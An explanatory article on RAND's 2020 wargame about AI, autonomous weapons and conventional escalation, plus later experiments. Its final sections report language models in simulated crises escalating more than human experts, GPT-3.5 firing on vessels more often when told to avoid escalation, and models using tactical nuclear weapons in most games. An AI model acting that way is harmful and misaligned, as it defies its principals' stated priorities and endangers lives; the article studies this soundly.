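# RAND's "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines": a 2020 wargame on AI and escalation

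## The report and how its wargame unfolded

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons could affect deterrence between states and escalate a crisis or war. It deals with conventional (non-nuclear) conflict. The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US armed forces, published it in early 2020. Yuna Huh Wong is the first of its nine authors, followed by John Yurchak, Robert Button, Aaron Frank, Burgess Laird, Osonde Osoba, Randall Steeb, Benjamin Harris and Sebastian Joon Bae. Their work included a tabletop wargame set in a future East Asia, with China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. The players ended up in a shooting war by a route that neither side had predicted.

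In its summary of the project, RAND writes that deterrence has until now involved humans trying to dissuade other humans. Wong and her co-authors wanted to know what happens once machines do part of the thinking. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she asked, "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" Wong had studied political science and worked as an operations research analyst for the US Marines before she took up wargaming, and by the time of the interview she was codirector of RAND's Center for Gaming.

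RAND uses Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare in which human players' decisions shape events and are shaped by them in turn. Wong's wargame was exploratory, a type played once or a few times to raise questions and possibilities. Analytic wargames are more like scientific experiments. War on the Rocks described them in 2026 as games whose designers control the variables, run them at scale and test specific hypotheses. An analytic version of Wong's game might have fifty teams play the same crisis with AI advisers and fifty without, then count how often each group went to war. Playing a game once cannot establish such a rate. Wong bases the case for games on a remark by Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate who ran wargames at RAND, that people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, however intelligent they are.

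In a 2004 wargame sponsored by the US Air Force, escalation got out of control, surprising both the players and the people running it. The same had happened in several other major wargames of those years. The Air Force then commissioned *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study of the problem by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND. Uncontrolled escalation in a wargame is therefore not in itself a sign that AI caused it.

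### Deterrence, signals and escalation

Deterring an opponent means persuading it not to act by making the expected losses or risks of acting outweigh the gain. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) takes this definition from Alexander George and Richard Smoke's work on American foreign policy. For example, a country practises deterrence when it lines its coast with anti-ship missiles so that an invader would expect to lose much of its fleet on the way in.

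Junichi Fukuda, who wrote about the RAND game for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020, says that for deterrence to work, the opponent must be rational, and the deterring side must have the means to carry out its threats and must signal its intentions credibly. He thinks these conditions are hard to meet even when only people are involved, because even a rational opponent may not reason the way one expects.

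Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally rather than on oneself. In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin to deter a Soviet invasion of the city. Sacks explains the logic with an image from the strategist Glenn Snyder: such troops are a plate-glass window that an attacker must break to advance, and breaking it is sure to bring in the country that sent them. Much of what the United States did in the wargame was extended deterrence, because Japan was the country under direct pressure.

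The Berlin brigade was also a signal, meaning an action or statement intended to show an opponent or ally one's intentions or resolve. Sending troops abroad is a fairly strong signal because the sender commits the resources up front. A leader can also make a public promise and stake their credibility on keeping it. Either kind of signal works only if the receiver understands it as the sender intended.

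Morgan and colleagues at RAND define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold one or more of the participants consider significant. A state can therefore unknowingly cross a threshold that only its opponent considers significant. This is called inadvertent escalation, and it happens when a state acts deliberately and does not consider the act escalatory, but the other side does.

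In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, one of the report's nine authors, describes a hypothetical war around 2030 in which NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltics. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO would see this as a logical part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could take the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm those forces, and could feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can.

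Accidental escalation starts from an event that nobody intended, such as a malfunction. For example, an air-defence battery in automatic mode might mistake an airliner for a bomber and shoot it down, and the airliner's home country might strike back. In both accidental and inadvertent escalation, the wider war comes as a surprise, but the two call for different remedies. Morgan and colleagues at RAND treat inadvertent escalation as a problem of clarifying thresholds, so that each side knows what the other will not tolerate, and accidental escalation as a problem of managing one's own forces. The distinction helps in following the wargame because every step in Fukuda's account is a deliberate move by one side or the other, not a malfunction.

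Crisis stability is the degree to which rivals in a confrontation can avoid war without backing down. It is low when each side believes that whoever strikes second will have few weapons left. Laird expects autonomous weapons to lower it because a state that fears a sudden attack by fast machines has a motive to attack first. Strategic stability is a broader condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. The usual example is the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, when each superpower knew that the other could answer any first strike with a devastating one of its own. The example fits only partly, because the arms race continued.

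### Machines that choose their own actions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once activated, chooses and carries out actions without further human instruction. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets in this way. The "thinking machines" of the title are autonomous systems equipped with AI. Fukuda distinguishes systems that are "autonomous at rest", meaning software such as a planning aid or a program that fends off cyberattacks, from those that are "autonomous in motion", such as drones. Both kinds appear in the game.

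A ship, aircraft or vehicle is manned if it has people on board, whether or not it is autonomous. A drone that a pilot flies from another continent is unmanned but not autonomous. A warship with a crew of hundreds is manned, even when its missile defences fire on their own.

Military writers describe the human share in a decision by a person's place relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting:

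- With a human in the loop, a person makes the final decision, as when a drone pilot has to release each missile.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. An officer watching a ship's automatic defences with a hand near the off switch is in this position.
- With humans out of the loop, people take no part in the decision. A program that blocks a network intrusion before anyone has noticed it works this way.

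The last arrangement often results from machine speed, meaning decisions and actions too fast for a person to follow or stop. Fukuda's examples include the active protection systems on ground vehicles, which try to intercept an anti-tank rocket in flight, with no time to ask the crew. In cyber and electronic warfare, he argues, a defender facing an automated attacker has to let its own machines respond because waiting for a human would be a fatal delay. Other autonomous systems are slow enough for people to stay involved. For example, software that combines sensor reports into a picture of the battlefield can leave the decision to the commander, but a commander who does not understand how the software reached its advice may have little control despite being in the loop.

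Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons. Laird points out that remotely piloted drones depend on communications links, which cause delays and can be jammed by an enemy, while autonomous weapons could keep operating without them. Autonomous weapons could also fight in swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap vehicles that coordinate their own movements, and they would put fewer soldiers at risk. But Laird also describes the problem behind Wong's question. Once military action moves faster than political decisions, leaders have little time to exchange signals, consider diplomatic options or look for a way out, and they may lose control of how far the fighting goes.

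### The scenario

Wong said in her interview with RAND that the wargame was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia. Japan, South Korea and the United States were pooling their strength to hold China in check. All of them had AI and autonomous systems.

This was a reasonable guess about the future. Fukuda noted at the end of 2020 that neither China nor the United States had yet deployed such fighting machines forward on a large scale. Both had made plans to move in that direction. The Chinese government announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead in AI theory, technology and application by 2030, and the Communist Party had set 2035 as the target for basically completing the modernisation of the armed forces. The Pentagon had been developing AI for defence since November 2014, when it launched its "Third Offset Strategy" to regain a military edge through new technology, and it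 published an AI strategy in February 2019.

The United States and China had taken different public positions on human control. A 2012 Pentagon directive required designers of autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human oversight of the use of force. Sacks calls China's position more ambiguous because in 2016 Beijing called for a binding United Nations protocol to prohibit autonomous weapons, and a year later it issued the AI plan that became the foundation for developing its own.

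### The moves

According to Fukuda, the game opened with China announcing that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with the game's first hostile act, a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's centralised AI decision-support system. Nobody was hurt, and losing the link had little effect on the ship because China's carriers were not very modern.

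To show that they could defend themselves, the United States and Japan then held large joint exercises around the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group in the East China Sea that Japan administers and China claims. During the exercises, they set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, so the ships could fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order.

There is a military reason to switch weapons to autonomous operation, since missiles are fast, but doing so can also send a message. One of RAND's insights from the game was that players chose different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Sacks, drawing on the report, explains why an opponent might believe the signal. A side that openly makes a weapon autonomous has taken the decision to respond out of human hands, so nobody can lose their nerve if the enemy crosses the line. China observed the exercises without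 attacking the ships or giving up its aims.

China then declared a limited blockade of Japan, and its AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one port. A blockade normally works by cutting off a country's trade, but this one left the rest of the coast open. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in it. China may have intended a show of restraint, or a warning that more could follow, but if so the Americans did not read it that way, and the blockade failed.

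China then took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations, a term that in naval history means attacking merchant ships without warning. It used AI and ship-launched drones to stop Japanese civilian vessels from leaving port, and it sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Fukuda suggests that the sinking may have looked low-risk because the ship had no crew. But Japan and the United States responded by sending anti-submarine forces to counter the blockade, and these forces began hunting crewed vessels.

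China replied by shooting down some of the allies' unmanned, autonomous anti-submarine aircraft. Again nobody died, but Japan and the United States now considered China's behaviour unacceptable. They sank a manned Chinese submarine, whose crew were the first people to die in the game.

Wong told RAND that before the game, the research team had speculated about a world in which only robots destroy each other and nobody cares or even notices. The middle of the game partly resembled this, since the only losses were a crewless freighter and some crewless aircraft, but the allies plainly did care. Wong said the deaths in the submarine then "really raised the temperature" and that "it was a different game after that."

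She also said the machines had escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage. This fits the one-ship blockade, which China's AI directed and the Americans could not make sense of. It fits the sinking of the submarine less well because, according to Fukuda, Japan and the United States made that decision themselves after watching China's conduct over several moves.

China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and US fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets' missile defences did not stop every missile, and the allies suffered damage and casualties. Within two moves, a confrontation that had mostly destroyed equipment had become one in which both sides had lost people.

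Japan and the United States pulled their ships out of range of China's missiles. China treated the withdrawal as the outcome it wanted and declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers in retaliation if play had continued.

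## Why the game escalated, and what the authors concluded about signalling and deterrence

RAND concluded, among other things, that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. In his Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, Fukuda instead attributes the escalation to uncertainty about what principles the machines were acting on and to the sense that attacking something with no crew was a minor escalation. He considers speed dangerous in general but does not name it as a cause in this game.

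### What speed explains

One way to test RAND's finding is to ask which moves would have changed if the machines had been slower. The one-ship blockade would have been the same, since a destroyer can sit off a port for days, and the Americans would have found it just as pointless if China's AI had taken a week to recommend it. The allies sank the Chinese submarine after watching China's conduct over several moves, so they had time to consider the decision. China's missile attack was retaliation for the submarine, and nothing in Fukuda's account suggests that the Chinese side had only seconds to choose it.

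Speed may have mattered more in the middle of the game, when China sank the crewless freighter and later shot down the allies' anti-submarine aircraft. If machines made those decisions faster than Chinese commanders could follow, China went from blockading to sinking a ship before anyone in charge had weighed the consequences. Fukuda traces both events to China's habit of leaving battlefield decisions to AI, but he doesn't say how long the decisions took. He condenses about twenty pages of the RAND report into seven bullet points, so he may have left out moments when time ran short. The fleets' missile defences did have to work at machine speed in the last exchange, but by then China had already chosen to attack, and the defences served only to limit the damage.

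So speed is a plausible cause of the attacks on unmanned targets, and a poor explanation of the two steps that killed people.

Inadvertent escalation explains the game better than speed does. China attacked the freighter and the aircraft on purpose, apparently thinking the risk was low, but Japan and the United States found the attacks intolerable. That would have been inadvertent escalation at any pace. The sinking of the submarine was different because the allies had decided that China had gone too far and meant to hit back, even if they did not foresee a full-scale missile attack in reply.

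### Advice nobody could interpret, and targets nobody was aboard

When a human commander does something odd, the other side can at least ask what that person is trying to achieve. The American players had no good way to do this with the blockade. Fukuda points out that people may not understand how their own machines reach decisions, let alone an opponent's. The Chinese players may not have been able to explain the lone destroyer either, in which case there was no message for the Americans to find. The blockade did little harm in itself, but it mattered because China took a harder line after it failed.

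The harder line began with unmanned targets. Sacks makes the general argument that such operations are tempting because replacing people with machines lowers the risk of casualties, which removes some of the political obstacles to escalation. But the attacker and the owner may value the same target very differently. China saw the freighter as a ship with nobody on it, while Japan saw it as part of the country's trade. The loss also led the allies to send anti-submarine units to the area. The submarines they were hunting had crews, so the attack on an unmanned ship led, two steps later, to an attack that put lives at risk.

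Once people had died, China was under much stronger pressure to retaliate. Much of this escalation came from China's use of a crewed submarine. The allies had used unmanned systems in the anti-submarine fighting, so their losses there were machines. If the Chinese submarine had also been unmanned, the same allied decision might again have destroyed only equipment.

### Who decides and who is present

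Wong and her co-authors organised this idea into a grid. One axis is whether humans or machines make most of the decisions, and the other is whether humans or machines make up most of the force on the battlefield. Fukuda describes two of the four combinations. A third appears in James Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), an article on nuclear deterrence that discusses the RAND game.

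| | Mostly machines present | Mostly people present |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans decide** | Lower risk of escalation, lower cost of miscalculation (mainly the United States and Japan) | Traditional warfare |
| **Machines decide** | Higher risk of escalation, lower cost of miscalculation | Very high risk of escalation, higher cost of miscalculation (mainly China) |

In the top left cell, humans make the decisions, which takes longer and leaves time to find a way out. Johnson adds that people are likely to understand signals better than an algorithm does. If a mistake happens anyway, it destroys equipment rather than killing sailors, so the owner has less reason to retaliate. China's position in the game was the opposite. It let AI make many of its battlefield decisions, and its less modern forces put more people at risk.

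Johnson calls the case where machines both decide and fight the most speculative he discusses. A miscalculation there would kill fewer people, but no human judgement would slow things down, and theories of deterrence that depend on perception and intuition would be of little use. By the same logic, traditional warfare, where humans both decide and fight, should carry a lower risk of escalation than warfare where machines decide, but miscalculations would cause many deaths.

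The placements are approximate. Japan and the United States had crewed warships around the Senkakus, which is why China's missiles caused casualties, and they had handed those ships' missile defences to machines. The game is also awkward for the grid because the side in its safest cell was the first to kill anyone. Human decision-makers did put up with a blockade, a sinking and the loss of several aircraft before they used lethal force, and a machine might have fired sooner. But keeping humans in charge delayed the lethal step and did not prevent it. The danger of one side's posture also depends on the other's, since allied restraint about sending people did not protect the people China had sent.

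Fukuda also concludes from the same comparison that the less escalatory approach taken by Japan and the United States left them passive. This is partly because a side that deliberates before it acts and can tolerate losing machines is less likely to escalate, but its opponent can try one provocation after another at little risk and choose when to raise the stakes. China did this with the blockade, the submarine campaign and the attack on the aircraft. The American cyberattack opened the hostilities, but from the blockade onwards the allies were mostly reacting. For a government deciding how much control to give its machines, this is probably the hardest problem in the game, because the posture that lowers the risk of war may also give the opponent more room to coerce.

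### Fast and slow machines

The report's second grid sorts the machines themselves by whether they are software or systems that move, and by whether they operate at machine speed or slowly enough for people to take part. The examples below are Fukuda's.

| | Machine speed | Slow enough for people to take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | A program that counters cyberattacks automatically | The F-35 fighter's system for combining sensor data on the pilot's visor |
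| **Physical system** | The Aegis missile defence system on a warship | A loitering weapon, which searches an area for a target to attack |

Fukuda thinks that faster systems generally carry more risk of escalation and that physical systems often do too, but he allows for exceptions. A cyber counterattack can cause serious escalation even though it involves no moving vehicle. Missile defence is very fast, but it reacts only to incoming objects, and a supervising officer can reduce the risk of shooting at the wrong target. Offensive systems need to be judged individually.

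The wargame is a test of this rule. Its most baffling move, sending one destroyer to one port, came from an AI giving advice about an operation that unfolds over days, so the AI seems to belong with the slow software. Fukuda considers the risk from such software limited because a person stays in the loop, though he acknowledges that the person may not understand the basis of the advice, which weakens this safeguard.

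Wong told RAND that governments need to ask before a crisis whether some systems are inherently more escalatory. The report recommends assessing new operating concepts as well as new systems. Assessing both is useful because the same missile defence can run with people in, on or out of the loop, and assessing the hardware alone would not reveal that difference.

### Crews, drones and allies

RAND also concluded that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones. As with the Berlin brigade, having people aboard makes an attack riskier for the attacker. China's conduct towards the allies fits this quite well. It destroyed an uncrewed freighter and uncrewed aircraft, but it did not fire on the crewed fleets until the allies had killed Chinese sailors. However, the allies sank the Chinese submarine despite its crew, so having people aboard may not deter an opponent that is angry enough.

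RAND also found that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a reduced security commitment. This can be consistent with the previous finding, that drones may deter less, if the ally and the opponent judge the change differently. Suppose the United States replaced a crewed squadron in Japan with a larger force of armed drones. Japan might count the weapons and feel as well protected as before, while China might notice that it could now shoot at American forces without killing an American. That would be bad for extended deterrence, since the ally would be reassured by a force that the opponent felt free to attack. RAND concludes more cautiously that unmanned and autonomous systems could affect both extended deterrence and the ability to reassure allies.

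### Machines as readers of signals

"Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines" predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation, which are hard to read because they often consist of doing less. In his RAND commentary, Laird describes an adversary that scales down its operations to make room for negotiations. Autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. Johnson worries about an opponent who combines resolve with restraint, showing that it will fight if it must while trying to avoid a fight.

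This is a reasonable prediction about software built to win engagements, which is what people had in mind in 2020. But in the game's clearest failure of understanding, it was the American players who could not interpret an action that a machine had directed. The authors argue more broadly that deterrence now also depends on humans understanding machines, machines understanding humans, and machines understanding each other. Johnson notes that a machine would also have to understand the commanders on its own side.

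### Handing over the decision

The reasoning behind using autonomy settings to show resolve is older than AI. It is usually illustrated with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver's threat to keep going is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be a disaster for both. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. In the military version, a government hands the decision to a machine to make a similarly disastrous threat believable.

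Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this argument for nuclear threats in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats, with or without an automated launch system. All three studies produced some evidence that automation made the threats more credible or more effective, but the results were not fully consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional threats, the subject of the RAND game, to future research. They also stress that automating nuclear launch would be extremely dangerous, regardless of its effect on credibility.

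In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel deters the other driver only if he sees it happen. Johnson cites the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's image of a player who is drunk, blind and without a steering wheel, and applies it to a state that has automated its response but cannot communicate the fact. Such a state takes on all the danger of the commitment without deterring anyone. The Soviet Union does this in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where it builds a doomsday machine and has not yet told anyone. Autonomy settings are especially hard to show because a warship looks the same whether or not its computer needs permission to fire. The crew can presumably also switch the setting back, and an opponent who suspects this has no reason to back down.

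Another problem with the signal in the wargame was that Japan and the United States automated missile defences, which any crew would willingly use against an incoming missile. Removing the human choice makes a threat more credible only when the opponent doubts that a human would carry it out. Automating the defences may have shown that the allies were ready to fight, but it did not commit them to anything they would otherwise have hesitated to do. China watched the exercises and then put pressure on Japan at a port instead.

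Sacks works out the conditions for success with a hypothetical blockade. A defending country places autonomous weapons in a line and programs them to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. An aggressor approaches with crewed ships. What happens depends on whether the weapons reliably do what their owner intends, and on whether the owner has managed to convey this to the aggressor:

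- **Tripwire Deterrence:** the weapons are reliable and the aggressor knows it. Both sides know where the line is and what will happen to a ship that crosses it. Sacks considers this the most stable case.
- **Tripwire Bluff:** the weapons are unreliable, but the aggressor believes in them. The peace lasts until the aggressor starts to doubt, and then it has a motive to call the bluff.
- **Single-Side Uncertainty:** the weapons are reliable, but the aggressor does not know whether to believe it. It may sail into a blockade that works perfectly.
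- **Brinkmanship Deterrence:** the weapons are unreliable and the owner has not conveyed what they can do. Neither side knows what will happen when the ships arrive.

A country can move between these cases. Better training data can make its weapons more reliable, and testing them where the opponent can watch can make that reliability believable. Sacks therefore favours open testing, but it would show a rival how the weapons work, which both Washington and Beijing have strong reasons to keep secret. Even his most stable case assumes that nobody crosses the line by mistake, since a captain with a navigation fault would meet the same response as an invader.

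### Laird's warnings and Lonergan's doubts

Laird sets out four ways in which autonomous weapons could make a crisis between the United States and Russia less stable. One is the pressure to strike first. He thinks a similar pressure could arise during a war, when a state that expects to lose quickly might raise the intensity of the fighting, possibly to nuclear use. Another is that military action could move too fast for political leaders to control. Commanders like to act faster than their opponent can decide, and Laird remarks that doing this to a nuclear power is different from doing it to Iraq or Serbia. He also fears that Russia would see the weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces, as in his Kaliningrad scenario, because it already sees American precision weapons that way. The fourth is the poor signalling described above.

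The wargame supports these arguments unevenly. In Fukuda's account, fear of losing its forces to a sudden strike did not lead either side to attack, and nobody mistook a conventional attack for an attempt to destroy nuclear weapons. Political leaders may have lost control in the attacks on the freighter and the aircraft. Only the trouble with signals appears clearly, and it was people rather than machines who misunderstood them. Laird's case therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, with limited support from the game he worked on. The game does not refute him, because he was writing about a different pair of countries and a faster kind of war.

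The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is sceptical of sweeping claims about how AI will affect deterrence. Her example is the suggestion by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could tempt a state into a preventive strike to disarm that rival. In her own account, autonomy and speed can make threats more credible but can also undermine reassurance, and the opacity of AI systems makes signalling harder.

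Deterrence depends on reassurance as well as threats, though reassurance gets less attention. Johnson includes it among the basic requirements, since the opponent has to believe both that it will suffer if it acts and that it will be left alone if it doesn't. A weapon that fires without human approval strengthens the first belief but weakens the second, because the opponent may wonder whether the weapon will fire even without provocation. This helps reconcile Lonergan with Laird. Laird fears a first strike largely because reassurance might fail, and the danger becomes serious when a state thinks that holding back will not keep it safe.

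Lonergan's more measured view fits the wargame better than the idea that machines escalated the war beyond human control. AI made one important move impossible to understand and may have hurried two others, while the absence of crews on some targets made using force seem low-risk. The rest of the escalation came from anger at losses and retaliation for deaths, which can escalate a conflict even when no AI is involved.

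## What one tabletop game can show, and what later evidence adds

An exploratory wargame can show that something is possible. In this one, the allied players' reaction to losing crewless equipment cast doubt on the research team's idea of a robot war that nobody would care about. Because the game was played only once, it cannot show how much of the escalation the machines caused.

Exploratory games can also reveal things that experts have overlooked, as Schelling argued. A planner working alone could list a hundred possible Chinese moves and leave out a blockade of one port by one ship, but a player who meets that ship in a game has to respond to it.

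Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that when people play a game only once or twice, how and why they decide is as valuable as what they decide, so they consider the discussion after the game essential. The American players' bewilderment at the lone destroyer is evidence about their reasoning. A list of moves would omit it and record only that a ship sat outside a port and the blockade failed.

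Some wargamers think the method should not aim for more than this. One article in War on the Rocks says that people who look for quantitative rigour in a wargame fundamentally misunderstand what the method can produce. RAND's staff divided over a similar question in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one group modelled deterrence with game theory and economics, while another took a more social-scientific approach and wanted to understand intuition and judgement. The dispute matters here because RAND's finding that speed led to inadvertent escalation is a causal claim, which watching players closely can suggest but cannot confirm.

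### What the RAND game leaves open

The RAND result could have come from a crisis that escalates in nine out of ten games or in one out of ten. The game therefore provides very little evidence of how likely such a war is.

RAND also didn't run the game without AI for comparison, and the allies might have sunk a Chinese submarine in that version too. A proper comparison would need many teams. If half of all teams went to war without AI and 70% did so with it, designers would need about 93 teams in each group, by the standard formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

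RAND is cautious in most of its claims. It calls the report exploratory and "an initial examination", writes that machine decision-making *can* result in inadvertent escalation, and recommends wargaming more scenarios. Its claim that speed "did lead to" inadvertent escalation in the game is stronger and most needs a comparison.

Different players might also have produced a different story. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), both at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. People who have come to play out a crisis are unlikely to spend the day waiting for it to pass, though a real government might.

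In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023), RAND's Timothy Heath warns analysts against reusing combat games to study deterrence or the control of escalation. Military and political questions require different information, and he thinks it is exceedingly difficult to explore both rigorously in one game. Wong and her colleagues avoided this mistake because they were studying deterrence from the start, but their game still had to cover both whether missiles would get through a fleet's defences and how a government would react if they did.

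Another weakness is that no working AI commanded the Chinese navy, so people had to imagine what one would do. The lone destroyer is therefore good evidence of how people pictured a military AI before 2020, but much weaker evidence of how one would behave. Defense One (2025) warns that replacing human players with AI can mislead researchers who want to know why people make certain choices. People read other people well but often misread machines, so the researchers may end up studying how humans and machines interact. That would be an advantage for RAND's question, because Wong wanted to understand that interaction.

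Speed is harder to reproduce in a tabletop game. The person running the game can announce that a ship's computer has already fired, and the players can then discuss the news until the round ends. This shows how people respond to what fast machines have done, but not what two sets of fast machines would do to each other before anyone could step in. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices sharply down and most of the way back up in about half an hour. A tabletop game could include an unplanned sequence like that only if someone invented it.

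A direct test of RAND's claim would run the same crisis with fast machines and with slow ones. The main experiments since the 2020 game have varied factors other than machine speed.

### What players know about a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that earlier warnings about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had tested them. One warning it lists is that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation.

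All the players made decisions for Green State, a fictional nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance. One group also learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how capable it was or how Purple used it.

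In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, and four Green military advisers died. By the third round, Purple was striking targets across both countries and threatening to use nuclear weapons. CSIS had scripted these moves, so Purple escalated regardless of what the players did.

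Most of the comparisons found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Both groups chose similar kinds of response in the first round, with similar force overall, and later gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. They also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack. The exception was the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes and those who did not hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. The players who hit back harder hoped that greater force would make up for what they did not know.

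A hint of the same thing appeared in the first round. The informed group chose the mildest type of signal ten times and the uninformed group four times. Mid-level moves that would test Purple's capabilities and resolve made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices and 36% of the informed group's.

Like CSIS's uninformed group, the American players in the RAND game faced a rival whose AI they could not interpret. CSIS's experiment suggests that such ignorance can lead people to respond more forcefully. This finding concerns the AI's opacity rather than its speed, and the evidence for it is weak. Only one of CSIS's six main statistical comparisons showed a difference. Even if knowing about the AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. The 29 players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their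 responses were less informative than 29 separate opinions would have been.

CSIS interprets the similar results in the early rounds as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI. The experiment also had so few players that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

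### An AI weapon that misfires

Researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution recruited a larger sample for *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the next move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to China, which was trying to escalate in some teams' scenarios and to preserve the status quo in others.

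China's attitude affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is consistent with the RAND game, where the allies reacted mainly to what China had done. However, with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, such as half the teams making a choice in one condition and almost nine in ten making it in the other.

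The study deals with accidental escalation, which was absent from the RAND game as Fukuda describes it. It does not test RAND's claim, since every team had the same type of weapon and the researchers did not vary its speed.

Lamparth and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the experts with language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date, to simulate teams playing the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

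Some of the models' behaviour was unlike that of people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Adding three priorities from the president to the briefing, with protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last, made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. A commander who took advice from such a model could therefore get a more aggressive answer after asking for restraint. This serious risk comes from how a model responds to instructions and would exist at any speed.

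### Language models as the only players

In a 2026 paper, Kenneth Payne of King's College London described experiments without human players, in which three leading language models played nuclear crises against each other in 21 match-ups. Each model had to reflect on its situation and make a forecast before it acted. According to Panda and Reddie, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games. Tactical nuclear use, meaning use against military targets in a limited war, also occurred in 95%, and strategic nuclear threats in 76%.

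Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early US military attempts to replace human wargame players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons.

Panda and Reddie object to using Payne's results as evidence about human crises, though they note that Payne himself distinguishes between models and people. They define wargaming as a method for studying human thinking, so a game between language models provides data about language models. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve at length, but strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Payne suggests that the escalation may also come from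 a stage of training in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour.

The objection is right about human crises, but it matters less for Wong's question about machines that do part of the thinking. League and Dawson argue that the definition of wargaming should be widened to cover any decision-maker, because future decisions may come from people and AI working together. Payne's games could help show what the AI would contribute, but they do not test RAND's claim about conventional war, because they are about nuclear crises and do not compare fast machines with slow ones.

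It is also unclear why the models escalate. League and Dawson ran a nuclear crisis between AI players representing Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. At first, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

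This suggests that the players' goals matter more than any built-in tendency to escalate, but League and Dawson played each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways, either of which might explain the restraint. The AI players set their own goals in the first two versions, and in all versions they described their moves freely, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu.

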